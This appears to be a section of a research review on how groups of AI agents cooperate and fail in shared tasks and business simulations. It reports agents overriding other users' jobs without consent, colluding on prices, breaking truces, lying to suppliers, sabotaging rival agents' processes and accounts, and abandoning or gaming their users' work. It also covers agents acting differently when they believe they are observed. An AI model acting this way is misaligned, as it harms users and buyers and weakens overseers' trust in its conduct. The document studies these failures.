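Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios in four environments. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that is too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens (units of text that a model processes) and the budget is 100 million. In the second, four users each want a fix merged into shared software before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, which has to reschedule a routine patient to fit each one in. In the fourth, a group shares a food order or splits the price of a trip.

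The researchers compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with a team in which each user has their own agent and the agents can message one another. The table gives the results as percentages. For the computing budget and the software deadline, 100% means that the agents completed the most valuable work possible. For the clinic, 100% means that every urgent patient got a timely appointment and every displaced patient got a new appointment.

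| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| **Software deadline** | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| **Clinic** | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders, one user asked for something particular, such as only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

Exploitation explains little of the loss in these tasks, although they look like social dilemmas because each user gains by claiming more of the shared resource. When that resource was the computing budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it fell from 82% to 25%. The inactive agents never started their users' jobs, so they weren't taking advantage of anyone. Many of the agents that did act used tokens on jobs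 that never finished, and this was the behaviour most closely associated with the low scores of larger teams.

The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per session, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Yet sessions with such interference usually completed more valuable work than sessions of the same scenario without it. A benchmark that scored only the group's total would therefore favour agents that override their peers.

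In half of the clinic scenarios, each patient gave all the urgent facts in one call, and GPT-5.6 Sol's team had a 93% success rate, against 97% for its coordinator. In the other half, the facts arrived over several calls, and the team's rate was 57%, against 93% for the coordinator. Opus 5's team trailed its coordinator by 12 points in the first half and 14 in the second, so scattered facts can't be its main problem. Its agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than displace a routine one, which suggests they were, if anything, too considerate of strangers. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%. Its coordinator's rate was 84%, but the coordinator apparently did not have these instructions.

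In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had read it in only 47% to 67% of sessions. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 sessions, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Laboratory prompts include the whole visible record, so they can't reveal an agent's failure to read its messages.

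*Worse Together* mainly varies what agents know about one another and whom they work for. It does not vary time horizon, reputation or punishment, and agents have no later session in which to return a favour or retaliate. The comparison with a coordinator changes several things at once, because a coordinator has all the information, controls every action and has no rival.

### When everyone makes the same choice

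Using a shared resource well sometimes requires agents to behave differently from one another, which is hard for copies of one model. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could each request one of two services or wait. At most eight requests could succeed, and agents choosing independently with the best possible probabilities would average 7.4 successes. After seeing a shared record of past successes, groups of all five models tested left capacity unused.

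The researchers then gave the agents numbers to read before choosing. In one condition all nine saw the same number, and in another each saw a different one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but there was less waste when the agents in a group saw different numbers. Presumably, agents that read the same number tended to crowd into the same service. An average request rate, like an average cooperation rate, doesn't show how choices are distributed within a group.

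A shared warning can have a similar effect. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning kept avoiding a road even though it was emptier. Of the 240 people who took part, 129 had average travel times under 60 minutes, and no agent did. The agents' behavior looks more like a response to the warning's wording than to incentives, because an agent that cared only about its travel time would have switched roads. Groups that mixed people and agents had lower total costs than groups of agents alone, but when a mixed group had many agents, the agents had higher costs than the people.

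Identical agents can also overuse a resource. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managing job queues on a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, copies of a model settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time. Similarity can give agents a reason to cooperate, as in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, but it also means that when one agent defects, the others may too.

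### Safety checks that nobody owns

Agents can fail as a group even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000. With 28 cases among 100 patients, catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445. No program could meet both requirements, so whoever built it had to choose which one to miss.

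A team of one manager and eight programmers sacrificed more of the patients and less of the savings than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. It was 36 points lower with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't reliably mean a small gap on another.

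Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and less likely to fix the dangerous results they found. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. However, the model that labelled these behaviours knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

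This resembles the temptation to leave costly punishment to others, but these agents had no private payoff to protect. They may have followed their instructions, which gave each programmer one module to write.

Of the five features, this experiment comes closest to varying observability. In some versions, agents reviewed each other's work or shared a group chat, but neither reliably closed the gap. Unlike in a repeated game, however, agents could not later be rewarded or retaliated against for what others saw them do. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any file. In *Worse Together*, every version of a lead also helped the teams sharing a computing budget, but letting only a lead place the group orders did no better than rerunning the session.

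### Sellers who cooperate at buyers' expense

The payoff table of a social dilemma includes everyone whom the players' choices affect. Markets have buyers too, and cooperation between sellers can harm them. Suppose n sellers pay c for a product and all charge p. If customers always buy from the cheapest seller and divide themselves equally when prices match, each seller earns (p − c)/n per customer. A seller who cuts the price very slightly gets every customer and earns almost p − c. If the others respond by selling at cost from then on, keeping to the shared price pays when

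(p − c)/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ p − c, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is about 67% with three sellers and 87.5% with eight. Long horizons, visible prices and credible retaliation therefore help sellers keep prices high for the same reasons they support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Enforceable contracts, the most successful arrangement in CoopEval, could sustain a cartel just as well. For this reason, Tewolde argues that evaluators should ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

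Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents that bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic describes both as collusion, but the second case is less clear because competing sellers of identical goods also end up with matching prices. Knowing how far the prices were above cost would help distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic does not report this.

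The start-up Andon Labs has run the longest series of tests. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because each had a human pseudonym.

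Reece (2026), citing a TechCrunch article, describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell a drink that cost each of them $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This is exploitation in the strict sense, because GPT-5.6 Sol first obtained the cooperation that it then took advantage of. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance at its rivals' customers, which also left buyers slightly better off.

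Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These are counts rather than rates, and a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices might violate American competition law, but later proposed price floors and ways to divide up the products. In the July round it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400 and ahead of Kimi's $3,200.

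Collusion has varied from one Claude model to the next. An earlier one, Opus 4.6, formed a price cartel in the arena, as Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels than with previous models and no deception. The table adds figures from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| | Setting | Took part in or proposed price-fixing |
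|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Other business simulations | 4 of 12 runs |
| **Claude Fable 5** | Other business simulations | 9 of 12 runs |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Arena | 6 of 6 games |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Arena | 0 of 4 games |

The rivals differed between the last two rows, and neither of Opus 5.5's rivals colluded, so it may have had less incentive to collude. But in its written reasoning, Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, which is better evidence that the model changed than the absence of cartels alone. Fable 5's rate may be higher partly because it dealt with its rivals much more in general, as Andon Labs suggests.

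Opus 5.5 refused to collude, but it once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or its reasoning shows that it invented the number. By that standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers. It also took no part in collusion, and it won three of the four arena games. Any disposition these models have against cartels therefore does not extend to fair dealing in general.

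### When users' instructions conflict

Anthropic also studied agents with conflicting instructions. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. The agents shut down one another's processes, locked one another's accounts and disguised their own code as a rival's.

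These conflicts ended in a truce in 98% of runs with Mythos 5, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.6 reciprocated strictly in Affonso's games, which may help explain the escalation. If each agent mistakes the others' ordinary work for an attack and retaliates, real attacks soon follow. Retaliation works much better in a prisoner's dilemma, where a defection is unmistakable, than in a shared codebase, where an agent has to guess why its files changed.

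Agents can also reach a truce that fails their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which programming language ran fastest, and the losers kept to the agreement by abandoning the work their users had asked for. The agent working in Rust also looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other runs, agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide, which is probably what most users would want.

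### Agents that think someone is watching

Agents may act differently in a simulated job than when nobody is testing them. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) varied what agents read about their observers. In 100 sessions, four GPT-5.2 agents debated whether artificial intelligence is conscious. Between the first and last rounds, the variety of their vocabulary (the number of distinct words divided by the total) rose by 24% to 25% when they read that someone was monitoring and evaluating them, by 22% when the monitor was an automated system, and by 18% when researchers were an audience but not monitoring them.

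So a notice about observation can change how a model writes. The size of the change is harder to determine, because longer texts repeat more words and the agents with an audience wrote the longest messages. The experiment also has no payoffs and doesn't measure cooperation. SODE remains closer evidence on cooperation, though its notice concerned future opponents, not researchers.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which may partly explain their good conduct in simulations. But an agent that recognises a vending business as a simulation may also treat it as a game, and deceive suppliers and rivals more readily than it would deceive real companies. Researchers could test for both effects by running the same task with and without details that reveal the simulation.

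### From game scores to deployed agents

How an agent treats others in one task may not predict how it will treat them in another. When agents shared a computing budget, Opus 5 never interfered with another user's jobs without consent, but it proposed or joined a cartel in every arena game and broke more truces than its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol often took over other users' jobs but broke few truces. The tasks' different goals may explain some of this. The shared-budget task asks an agent to finish a researcher's jobs, while the arena asks it to make as much money as possible, and a stated goal can also greatly change how a model plays matrix games.

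The time horizon is also much less clear outside the laboratory. A vending machine agent runs for a known period of one year, but an agent working on shared software may finish in an afternoon while its user goes on working with the same colleagues for years. If the agent breaks a promise, the user may face the consequences long after the agent's task is over. When such an agent acts selfishly, a researcher can't tell whether it disregarded future interactions or assumed there would be none, as in games whose prompts state no horizon.

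Reputation has a different problem, which is that an operator can replace the model behind an account. A seller that had met Opus 5 in every game would have learned to expect proposals for a cartel. If the operator then switched to Opus 5.5 under the same account name, the account's record would be a poor guide to the new agent's behaviour. Pseudonyms like those in the July arena make this worse, because other agents can't look up which model they are facing.

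To learn whether game scores predict deployed behaviour, researchers need to test the same models in games and in work tasks. Anthropic ran both a repeated prisoner's dilemma and work tasks, but did not compare how each model did in the two. A useful experiment would measure how often a dozen models cooperate after a partner has cooperated and after a partner has defected. It would then measure how often the same models break an agreement, or override a peer without consent, in a shared workplace. Both parts would need the same stated goal and the same expected length of relationship. If the models that exploit cooperators in the games also broke agreements at work, developers could use the games as a quick early warning. Otherwise, they would need to test each kind of job separately.
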